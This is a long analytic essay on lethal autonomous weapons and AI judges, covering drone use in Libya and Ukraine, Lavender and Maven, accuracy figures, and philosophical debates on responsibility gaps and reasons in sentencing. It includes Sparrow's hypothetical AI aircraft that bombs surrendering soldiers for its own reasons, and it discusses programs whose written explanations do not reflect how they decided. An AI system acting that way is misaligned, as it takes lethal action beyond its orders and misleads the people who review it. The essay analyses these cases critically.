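In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's government had used drones against the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives into its target, and described the weapons as able to attack without a data link to their operators. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the passage in its case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel did not state for certain that these systems killed anyone, as *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, points out, although newspapers took the report as the first case of an autonomous weapon killing someone. A person can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and nobody has published evidence of which mode the operators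 used.

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more independence. If the enemy cuts the radio link in the last seconds of an attack, a drone that depends on its pilot will miss. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of the Lupynis, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot steers it towards the enemy and selects a target on his screen. The drone then locks on and flies the last 500 metres by itself. By the American definition this is not an autonomous weapon, because a human chose the target and the software only tracks it.

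Other drones look for the target themselves. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a Ukrainian expert who says an operator can guide a drone to the right area, where it can search for and identify the target even if it loses contact with the operator. This counts as autonomous under the definition states agreed in Geneva, since the human has chosen only a place and a category. The expert doubts that operators will disappear soon, because a drone that flew 200 kilometres on its own might make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

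The clearest reported case of machines killing people without any human choosing them is a 2024 test of ten drones. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) revealed that Ukraine had sent them out with instructions to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying "we know everything will be dead". Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found the remains of a truck and "a couple of soldiers".

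This is one man's account, and he works in the industry. Nobody saw the drones choose their victims. The test is also weak evidence of whether machines can distinguish soldiers from civilians, because these drones apparently did not have to. If the attack was lawful, it was because its planners had picked a place with no civilians.

### Arkin's case for machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers, though not perfectly. He thinks this would save civilian lives, so engineers should try to build such robots.

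Arkin argues that a robot could hold fire until it is sure, because an army can accept losing it, whereas a soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may fire because waiting could get him killed. A robot also need not panic or be angry about a friend's death. Arkin mentions "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, and cites the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot could combine data from many sensors before firing, and that one working alongside soldiers could report their crimes.

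Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those who were angry, or had lost a member of their team, behaved worse. These findings give good reason to think anger causes abuse. But the survey did not measure how often soldiers kill people unlawfully, which is the rate a robot would have to beat to prove Arkin right.

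An army can remove the fear without removing the human, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger and can wait as long as a robot could. Arkin worries that such pilots kill too easily because distance makes the victims seem unreal. But neither the Barisha nor the Minab strike appears to have had much to do with a soldier's terror or rage. The ability to combine information, which Arkin also cites, would have helped in Minab, and software can provide it while people still decide whether to fire.

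An Israeli intelligence officer made a version of Arkin's argument to the Guardian in 2024. He said he trusted Lavender's statistics more than he would trust a soldier who had just lost a friend, and that everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. He also said that the machine's coldness had made the work easier. This is a problem for Arkin's argument because, although a program has no desire for revenge, the people who use it may, and they decide what score makes someone a target and how many bystanders may be killed. +972 reported that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender marked, which the army disputes. If the report is right, a machine without anger would have carried out that policy faithfully, and without the pity that sometimes makes a soldier hold fire.

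### Surrender, part-time fighters and proportionality

Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the problems that engineers still have to solve. In some places this mostly means recognising objects, and a program that attacks only tanks on an empty plain may make few legal mistakes. Other legal rules depend on what people are doing and why.

An enemy who wants to surrender may raise his hands, wave a shirt or drop his rifle and walk forward, and some fighters fake surrender to get close. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its pilots understood and led him to their lines. A program trained to recognise only uniforms and weapons would have detected his uniform but not his gesture. Engineers could train it to recognise raised hands too, but it would also need a way to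 accept the surrender, and a drone that destroys itself on impact cannot take prisoners.

It is even harder to judge whether a civilian who fights part of the time is a lawful target. A farmer who buries a bomb beside a road is a lawful target while he does it, but generally not while he ploughs his field the next morning. A camera might show a man digging on both days. Lavender used data about a man to estimate whether he belonged to an armed group, so that the army could attack him at any hour. This avoids having to interpret what he is doing at the moment, but it relies entirely on the estimate being right. According to the copy of the +972 article in the AI Incident Database, the program marked some people who had only a loose connection to militants, or none.

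Software can help with proportionality by estimating how many people are in a building. The military advantage of destroying the building depends on the commander's plan, so a building that is vital now may be useless a few days later. Even with both estimates, somebody has to decide how many lives that advantage is worth. A program could apply a ratio that its makers chose in advance, but the judgement would then be theirs, made before anyone knew about this building.

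Arkin can answer that a robot should hold fire whenever it is unsure, and this is the strongest part of his case. Soldiers also misread gestures and misjudge proportionality, and they have more reason than a robot does to shoot anyway. But armies would have to want weapons that hold fire when unsure, and the systems in use today are mostly marketed on speed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one whose systems decide in microseconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that current targeting systems mainly aim to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

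### What the accuracy figures measure

Armies and journalists have published a few accuracy figures, which measure different things. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its Avengers software, which learns from 5 million battlefield images, identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time. The ministry gives no figure for how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, an error that matters far more to civilians than a missed target. Lavender's 10 per cent error rate is the share of the people it marked who should not have been on the list. According to +972, this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, and the Israeli army's own staff decided who counted as a militant.

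Livingstone reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in an American army corps got 84 per cent right when the software got about 60, and that the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. This is one of very few direct comparisons, but it is more than two years old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Khlaaf cites a range of 30 to 60 per cent and says that such systems are not very different from indiscriminate attacks. That doesn't follow from the figure alone, because a program that fails to identify four objects in ten, and leaves those four alone, is unhelpful but not indiscriminate.

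Even with complete error rates, we can't tell how well a weapon will perform until we know where an army will use it. If a program flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of civilian ones, almost all the vehicles it flags near a front line will be military, because nearly all the traffic there is. In a city with hardly any military traffic, most of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

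| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 900 | 100 | 810 | 10 | about 1% |
| City | 10 | 990 | 9 | 99 | about 92% |

The program is equally accurate at the front and in the city. It might do as well as a soldier at the front, but an army that fired at everything it flagged in the city would hit eleven civilian vehicles for every military one.

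Civilian death counts give only limited evidence of how well AI targeting works. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures that Shabibi took from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most of the increase in deaths came from there being more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. Shabibi accepts that nobody can isolate the software's effect. The United States had loosened its rules for attacks in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures still count against the claim that AI targeting has already made American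 strikes safer for civilians, because they show no such improvement.

### Why the assumption is harder to test than in court

Researchers have partly tested the equal-performance assumption for courts by checking forecasts against what defendants later did. Such checks are seldom possible in war, because strike records are usually secret and the person targeted, who could best say whether he was a fighter, is often dead. The army that carried out the strike also has an interest in counting the dead as combatants, and its enemy in counting them as civilians.

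The New York bail researchers lacked outcomes only for the defendants whom judges had detained. In war, investigators examine only some of the people an army killed and hardly ever those it considered and spared, so it is difficult to tell whether a system that selects few targets is correctly sparing civilians or failing to recognize combatants.

The enemy also tries to make the machine fail. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire, but they do not keep adapting to defeat COMPAS. Soldiers paint vehicles, hang nets over them, build dummies and move in civilian cars, and Livingstone reports that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting. A program that did well last year may do badly once the enemy learns how it identifies targets. Tricks fool human observers too, but a trick that fools one program will fool every drone that runs it.

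Battles also differ from the examples a program has learned from. Khlaaf argues that AI is most likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, and that war produces more of these than other settings. Ukraine's collection of combat footage should reduce the problem there, where the same kinds of vehicles fight over the same kinds of fields. It would help much less in a city in another country, against fighters without uniforms.

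An army could still compare soldiers and software fairly by showing both the same recorded footage, including surrenders, decoys and ordinary farmers, and checking their answers against what investigators later established. Armies may well do this in private. They have a good reason not to publish the results, because an enemy who knew the conditions in which the software fails could use them to hide from it.

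## Who is responsible when a machine's decision is wrong

Even machines that decide as well as people do will sometimes pass an unjust sentence or kill the wrong person. When a person does this, we can blame her if she was careless or malicious. Some philosophers think that when a machine does it, there may be nobody we can fairly blame, and that armies should therefore not use autonomous weapons, however rarely the weapons make mistakes.

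### The argument for a responsibility gap

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) argues that this becomes unfair once machines learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can then predict, even in principle, how the machine will behave. Matthias concluded that society must either refuse to use such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

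This worry rests on two conditions found in most accounts of blame. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known that it might happen. We do not blame a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, or a host who serves walnuts to a guest with an allergy that neither of them knew about. But we do blame people whose lack of control or knowledge was their own fault, such as a driver who never had his brakes serviced or a host who forgot that the guest had mentioned the allergy.

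The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified them. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing will frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and his reasoning comes to this:

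1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a death only if he had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
3. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon neither control nor foresee its choice of targets.
4. Nor does the commander who sends it into battle.
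5. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. There is no other plausible candidate.

If all six are true, armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy requires, at the least, that somebody accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that otherwise we treat him like vermin. Responsibility also matters in practice, since nobody could prosecute war crimes if nobody was responsible for them. Sparrow allows that every war includes accidents for which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this lack of responsibility normal, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

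Sparrow excuses the programmers unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on the responsibility by using it anyway. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers did not intend and could not have predicted, and he compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

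The commander is a harder case. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and we hold him responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning covers the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But he argues that if a future weapon, unlike a shell, really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders will influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for its choices. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers. The officer who sends a child to fight does not fully control him, because the child makes his own decisions, but the child is too young for us to hold him responsible either.

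Sparrow's argument, by his own account, does not apply to every weapon that meets the official definition of autonomy. In Ukraine's reported test near Chasiv Yar, whoever chose the area and the instructions was responsible for what the drones killed there.

### Control over a risk

Many critics argue that commanders remain responsible even for more sophisticated weapons. Wood (2024) points out that in almost every case one or more people decided to deploy the weapon, and they are obviously responsible for that decision and everything that follows from it. Unlike Matthias, who treats unpredictability as an excuse, Seumas Miller (2025) treats it as a ground for blame in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon might behave unpredictably and kill people unjustly,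 and they used it anyway, they are morally responsible when it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Miller's model is an ordinary drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They kill the man together and are jointly responsible, though each did only part of it. Their responsibility does not shrink because many people share it, just as each of ten people who rob a bank together is responsible for the whole robbery, not a tenth of it.

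Sparrow could reply that deciding to use a weapon is different from deciding to bomb these particular men. It is, but we often blame people for running a risk even though they could not choose the result. A man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground does not choose which child it bites, or whether it bites any, but he controls whether the children are in danger, and that is enough for us to blame him when one is hurt. A commander likewise controls whether an autonomous weapon is over a town, even if he cannot control what it strikes.

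Commanders also usually know more than Matthias's argument suggests. Nobody can predict every decision a learning machine will make, but an army can measure how often its decisions are wrong. If +972's report about Lavender is right, anyone who approved bombing the people on its list knew that roughly one in ten should not have been there, though not which ones. If an army cannot estimate the error rate, perhaps because the weapon keeps learning during a mission, sending it among people is usually reckless, and we can blame the commander for that. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, accordingly argues that the ethical problem is that the machines are not predictable enough, not that they cannot bear responsibility.

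These replies narrow the gap but don't quite close it. Suppose an army has tested a weapon for years, found that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and uses it only where there are no civilians. In a combination of circumstances that no test included, it bombs men who are surrendering. The commander took a reasonable risk, and it would be unfair to blame him for the deaths. If he had sent a trusted pilot who murdered the same men, the commander would be just as blameless, but we could blame the pilot.

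The responsibility gap is narrower still, because it exists only when a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. A soldier who honestly and reasonably mistakes raised hands for a raised rifle has an excuse, so when a weapon makes that mistake, a human in its place would not have been to blame either. Sparrow avoids this problem by stipulating that the aircraft in his example knew exactly what it was doing. But most of the errors we have reason to expect from targeting software are misidentifications, such as taking a tractor for a tank.

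### What the law already covers

Many of the remaining cases are ordinary negligence, such as when a company skips its tests or an officer sends a weapon designed for open desert into a crowded city. Under the military doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is also liable for his subordinates' crimes if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, follows the legal scholar Neha Jain in looking to existing legal doctrines to fill the gap. Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, would use command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control, which is control substantial enough to make a person responsible for what a machine does.

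The doctrine works well for repeated errors. If a weapon fires on surrendering men, and the commander reads the report but sends the weapon out again unchanged, he is plainly to blame if it does the same thing again. He is to blame for the first shooting only if the tests should have warned him.

The doctrine, however, presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and serious crimes generally require a guilty mind. Seumas Miller holds that robots have no intentions, only functional states like those of the human immune system, which also detects and responds to things. If he is right, the weapon committed no crime that the commander could have prevented. Miller thinks there may be a legal gap, though he sees no moral one. Governments could deal with much of the legal gap by changing the rules. Armed forces can attach duties to particular posts, including duties about how to use a weapon,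 and discipline or prosecute people who neglect them.

Machines may make it easier to prove fault. Soldiers decide under fear and time pressure and remember badly, whereas software can record what information it used and which options it rejected. DKI APCSS argues that this audit trail gives investigators the evidence they need to hold a commander to account. The record only helps if someone outside the chain of command can read it, and armies seldom allow that.

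Compensation is simpler because it does not require blame. A state can pay the family of anyone its weapons wrongly kill, even if no officer was at fault, just as many countries make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. But the families may want more than money. Danaher has argued that people tend to look for somebody to punish when something terrible happens, and that as machines cause more of the harm, there will more often be nobody who deserves the punishment. He calls this a retribution gap.

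A retribution gap is dangerous because people's anger may land on whoever is nearest, such as a junior operator. It is less clear that the gap is an injustice. If nobody deserves punishment for a death, the state has not failed to give anyone their due, even by a retributivist's standards. The family's anger is still real, and a government that ignores it may lose their trust, but the government can explain what happened and compensate them without finding a culprit.

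How much we lose when there is nobody to resent for a machine's decision depends on what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the debate about machines repeats an older one about the "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude that we direct at people because of how they treat us. People who think these feelings are the core of responsibility will find a killing without a culprit especially disturbing, while those who think we hold people responsible mainly to prevent and repair harm will be less troubled.

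### The Kabul strike

Sparrow's argument implies that when people fight a war, there is somebody to blame for wrongful deaths. In practice, those deaths can still go unpunished. *A Moral Bind* (Chomanski 2023) describes the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first said the strike had been necessary to stop an Islamic State attack on its troops, but in September it admitted a tragic mistake. Investigators found no violation of the law, though they did not fully exonerate the people involved. Two senior generals then recommended that nobody be punished, and in December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

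Chomanski thinks this is typical, and cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan that explains why. American military justice depends largely on soldiers' own reports, and soldiers have little reason to report a possible crime. Their commander decides whether a case goes to trial, even though an investigation may call his own judgement into question.

Suppose an autonomous weapon had selected Ahmadi instead. Investigators could ask who sent it over a city, who wrote its targeting criteria, and what those people knew about its errors, and they could blame anyone who had made these choices carelessly. In the real case, they could also ask whether the people who decided Ahmadi was a threat had judged reasonably on what they saw. With the autonomous weapon, nobody would have made that judgement, so investigators would have one fewer group to blame. The difference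 would have meant little to Ahmadi's family, since the generals excused everyone in the real case.

Sparrow requires only that we can hold someone responsible, even if an army fails to do so. The United States could reform its military courts and start punishing careless analysts, but no reform would make a machine blameworthy, so the Kabul case does not refute him. But anyone who asks machines only to match how well people actually perform should also judge accountability by how often people are actually held to account. By that standard, if a machine made the decision, the family of a wrongly killed civilian would lose a small chance of seeing somebody punished.

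The loss is even smaller in court. In the United States and many other countries, a man who has served an unjust sentence generally cannot sue the judge, because the law protects judges from claims over their judicial decisions, even badly wrong ones. He can appeal, and sometimes the state compensates him. A state could offer him the same remedies if a program had passed the sentence, as long as the appeal court had enough information about the program to review what it did.

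A human judge who takes bribes can go to prison, and in some places a disciplinary body can remove a lazy one. A program does not take bribes, and if the people who build or buy it do, we could blame them. We could also blame a judge who was careless in deferring to the program. This leaves honest error, for which we hardly ever punish judges now. A prisoner is also alive to contest the mistake, so it matters less to him that someone is punished for it.

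### Accepting responsibility in advance

It may be impossible to find anyone to blame after an autonomous weapon does something wrong. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard therefore propose that the people who design, build or deploy the weapon accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They call this a moral gambit, in which those people hope that nothing will go wrong and agree to take the blame if it does. Those who accept responsibility would have to understand the system and its risks, and the army would have to audit the weapon and provide remedies for its mistakes. Chomanski examines the proposal in detail.

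Taddeo and Blanchard, who proposed the gambit, allow it only for non-lethal weapons, because someone who volunteered to take responsibility for a lethal one would be gambling with other people's lives.

A commander who accepts responsibility for a machine's decisions in advance may take on duties to explain, apologise and compensate, just as a woman who promises to pay her brother's debts then owes the money. Those duties are worth having, but she cannot make herself guilty of his burglary by promising to be. If the commander has taken every reasonable precaution, his consent may make it less unfair to punish him, but he still will not deserve it. If he took an unreasonable risk, he would be to blame even if he had not volunteered.

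Chomanski's own doubts are about institutions. An army that excused everyone after Kabul is unlikely to be strict with an officer whose machine damaged some property. If armies did become strict, he expects them to become too cautious, and he gives the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. Critics say the agency gets blamed when it approves a harmful drug but not when patients die waiting for a good one. In the early 1980s, its reviewers were ready to approve the first genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

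Similarly, a commander might leave a weapon unused even though it would have saved lives, because nobody would blame him for the deaths it could have prevented. Chomanski does not reject the gambit, but he thinks any rule about responsibility will affect both how often armies use these weapons when they shouldn't and how often they fail to use them when they should, and that we need to decide which error matters more.

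### Blaming the machine

Sparrow considers punishing the robot by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we found that we had punished the wrong one. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be like this. If one were, it would be a person, and an army that sent it into battle would be risking a soldier's life, which is what the army wanted to avoid by using robots.

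The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion from understanding rather than punishment. She argues that nobody can grasp what it means to inflict pain without having felt any, so a machine that feels nothing cannot act for moral reasons, however well it behaves. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we would still blame one of them for breaking somebody's arm. But they know fear, grief and humiliation, so their case shows that a moral agent can do without physical pain and leaves open whether it can do without feelings altogether. It is much harder to see how we could blame a being to which nothing had ever mattered.

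The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots. The case looks most promising if punishment is meant to change behaviour. After a wrongful killing, an army could restrict where the robot operates or rewrite the part of its program that led to the attack, and it could reform every copy at once. But a car maker does much the same when it recalls faulty brakes, and nobody considers that punishment. Punishment also condemns, and condemnation seems to need someone who could accept that they did wrong. A government can tell a grieving family that the killing was wrong without putting a robot on trial. A trial might even do harm if it drew attention away from the people who chose to use the robot.

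### Whether a gap would be bad

There is probably some responsibility gap, then, made up of wrongs caused by well-tested weapons that nobody deployed carelessly. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous machines create gaps but denies that these need be a problem. One objection, made in a reply to Königs, is that this makes no sense, because a gap that leaves everyone unmoved is like a calamity that bothers nobody. This is fair as a point about the word, since a responsibility gap is bad by definition if it means a harm for which someone *should* be responsible. But the definition doesn't settle whether someone should be responsible for every wrongful death, including those that no reasonable care would have prevented. Sparrow himself does not think so, since he accepts that some accidents in war are blameless.

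Some philosophers argue that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which every option seriously wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Such a choice can haunt a person for years, and leaving it to a machine might spare her that. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person even if it never troubles her, which gives us some reason to hand machines the decisions that are likely to go wrong.

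The argument that machines spare people guilt has some force in a hospital, where the doctor has done nothing to bring the choice about. In war it mostly favours the side that does the killing. A mother whose son died while he was trying to surrender gains nothing from the fact that no pilot has to live with it. Guilt is also useful, because a pilot who expects to live with a mistake for the rest of his life has a reason to check the target again.

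A more serious difficulty for the gap argument is that we may have to accept more deaths in order to have someone to blame. Suppose that in a certain kind of operation, soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, and somebody is at fault in 30 of these cases. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60, with nobody at fault in any of them. If an army used soldiers so that 30 families would have someone to blame, it would be accepting 40 more deaths, and the other 70 families would still have nobody to blame. Blame and compensation matter because people have a right not to be killed. It would be perverse to violate that right more often so that we could properly punish more violations.

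Now suppose that the autonomous weapons would also kill 100. Choosing the soldiers would then mean no additional deaths, and the possibility of blaming someone in 30 cases would be a good reason to prefer them. Sparrow's objection is therefore strongest when we grant the equal-performance assumption, that machines do as well as people and no better. Even then, its strength depends on how much the chance of blaming someone is worth, which looks modest after Kabul. If the machines would kill 95, a reasonable person might still prefer the soldiers, but it is hard to see how she could if they would kill only 60.

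All of these arguments start from a wrong that somebody has suffered. If Sparrow's aircraft had bombed soldiers who were still fighting, there would be no war criminal to look for. A burglar who gets the sentence he deserves cannot complain that nobody is to blame for it, because there is nothing to blame anyone for. Sparrow also says that an enemy's family is entitled to know who was responsible for his death and for what reasons, and he does not limit this to unlawful deaths. A family that asks this about a lawful killing wants somebody to answer for the decision, and neither compensation nor a court martial would give them that.

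## Who answers for a machine's decision when it is right

Suppose a program sentences a burglar to the four years he deserves, and the court gives him a clear written judgment. He has no ground for appeal, and nobody owes him compensation. Some philosophers think he can still complain. They say that he may not have been given the true reasons for his sentence, or that there may be nobody who takes responsibility for it, who has condemned what he did, or who understood what four years would mean for him.

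### Whether the stated reasons produced the sentence

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), Tasioulas tested machine judges against the ideal that people should live under known laws. He used an undemanding version of this ideal from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, which requires laws to be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials to decide cases in line with them. Machines seem especially well suited to this last requirement because they do not take bribes or get tired, so if they fall short even there, the case for them is weaker than it looks.

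Tasioulas thinks these principles matter mainly because they respect people's rational autonomy, which is their capacity to weigh reasons, reach a judgement and act on it. A shopkeeper who knows what the law forbids can plan accordingly, provided that courts apply the law she read. A reliable program can do that as well as a judge. But Tasioulas argues that a court respects someone as a reasoner only if it also shows him how the decision follows from the law. He can then understand the sentence, check it, challenge it if it is wrong, and see that the court considered his arguments. Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws* between two doctors, both of whom may prescribe the right medicine. The doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness, listens, and treats nobody without consent, while the doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and hurries to the next patient.

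A program's explanation can fail the burglar in several ways. The program's makers may keep its workings secret, or only engineers may understand them, or nobody may. An explanation can also be clear but give the wrong kind of reason. One program that learned to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures. Another, Lex Machina, apparently predicts the winners of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, the court could truthfully tell a company that it lost because of the law firm it hired, which would explain the result without justifying it.

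Finally, the reasons in the judgment may be good ones that had nothing to do with the decision. In some systems, one program decides and another writes the explanation. Tasioulas compares this to fool's gold. He wants the law to have caused the decision, as when a judge gives a four-year sentence because she has concluded that the law calls for it.

Volokh, who would appoint any AI judge whose opinions persuaded a panel of experts, sees no need for this. He says such a judge should give reasons that support its result, and that these may differ from how it reached the result. He imagines one AI judge, Hal, that applies programmed rules of law, and another, Robby, that generates millions of opinions and screens them against precedent. If the experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he would prefer Robby. He adds that human judges often cannot tell why they reached a decision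 either, and offer an explanation they hope will persuade.

Tasioulas wants true reasons partly as assurance that the court did not get the right answer by luck. Testing can provide that assurance, because a program that is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 is not just lucky. But suppose the burglar argued that his brother had pressured him into the crime, and the court stated in its judgment that it had considered this and found it unconvincing. If nothing he said had any effect on the decision, that statement is false, and he did not get the hearing the court told him he had. He could complain about this even if the sentence were correct, and he could make the same complaint against a human judge who had made up her mind before he spoke.

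Volokh cares about a judge's real reasons in some cases. He says we would condemn a judge who chose the result most likely to please the voters, and presumably we would do so even if her opinion was sound. Yet his AI judge would choose whichever result it could defend most persuasively. Legal experts are a better audience to please than voters, but the AI judge would still be choosing a result for its appeal to an audience.

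### Whether a program can have reasons at all

Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), argues that no program of the kind we now build from data could meet even a very low standard for reasons, however accurate it became. He imagines a Martian who can predict every judgment a human judge would write, word for word, from the positions of particles, and a "syntax monster" that can do the same from patterns in earlier texts. If either became a judge and ordered Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, Tom might ask why. The Martian could truthfully say only that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed this order, and the monster could cite only patterns of words. Neither would even be trying to show that Tom ought to pay.

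The creatures could replace an economist without this problem, because her forecasts rest on causes and correlations. But we expect a judge's decision to rest on something that could justify it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not require the justification to succeed. A judge who says only that there is a rule and she must apply it meets his standard, and he thinks even a tyrant's whim would meet it. On his account, AI does not meet it because it works by correlation and can only predict what people would regard as right.

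He also explains why a good justification written afterwards is not enough. In many cases several results are defensible, and none of them is right until a court has chosen it. The loser should accept the result because it came from a process that decides on reasons. In sentencing, for example, the reasons may support any term from three years to three and a half. If a judge picks the longer term, the burglar can at least be sure that someone with authority weighed his case. It is less clear that a process without reasons would wrong him here. Some places settle tied elections by drawing lots, and the losing candidate has no complaint, because no reason remained to prefer either candidate. He would have one if the officials had drawn lots in private and then published a justification based on the winner's merits.

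The weakest step in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is the move from "works by correlation" to "has no reasons". A critic can point out that judges' brains work by electrical signals, which are not reasons either. He replies that reasoning emerges from brain activity at a higher level, and that a program's statistics are already the higher level of what happens in its circuits. This reply works only if there is no level above the statistics at which the program applies a rule. That is probably true of a formula that adds up risk factors, but it is much less obvious for a language model, particularly now that developers train these models by rewarding correct answers as well as by having them predict what a person would write.

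A language model produces its text in small pieces, and everything it has written so far affects what it writes next. Its passages on the statute, the burglar's record and the argument about his brother can therefore influence the number of years only if it writes them before it states the sentence. Researchers could test whether they do by changing the penalty in the statute to see whether the sentence follows, or by deleting the passage about the brother to see whether the sentence changes. They could also alter a fact that the judgment never mentions, to see whether it was having an effect.

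Experiments give mixed evidence on whether legal considerations determine models' decisions. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy in Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, but the models in the large Chinese study changed their sentences over details that no court would give as a reason. Both experiments varied the facts of the case but not the written reasoning, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed to the decisions. This is also hard to know for human judges, since hardly any judge swayed by sympathy would say so in an opinion.

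If a model's sentences did follow from its stated rules, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument would be much weaker. If Tom asked why he had to pay, "because the statute requires it" would be a true answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that the rule affects the output only because similar rules appeared with similar outputs in the model's training. But law students also learn to apply rules by studying how courts have applied them.

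### Standing behind one person's sentence

Tasioulas thinks that even a program that followed rules written in plain language and gave truthful explanations could not answer for its decisions, because it could not consider whether the law deserves its support. A human judge commits herself to upholding the law, to deciding cases in line with it, and to the view that it requires this sentence for this burglar. Because she chose these commitments and could have refused them, for example by resigning, she can take responsibility for the sentence, and the burglar and the public can ask her to justify it.

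Tasioulas accepts that it is important that people chose to introduce the program, selected its training data and decided how to test it. But he distinguishes answering for a system from answering for a case, so these choices do not make people answerable for everything the program does. Suppose a minister introduces a program that passes 10,000 sentences a year. If the burglar asks her why, she can tell him about its accuracy, cost and speed, but she would give the other 9,999 offenders the same answer. If he asks why he got four years instead of three, she can only read him what the program printed, whereas a judge would have made that decision herself and could defend it.

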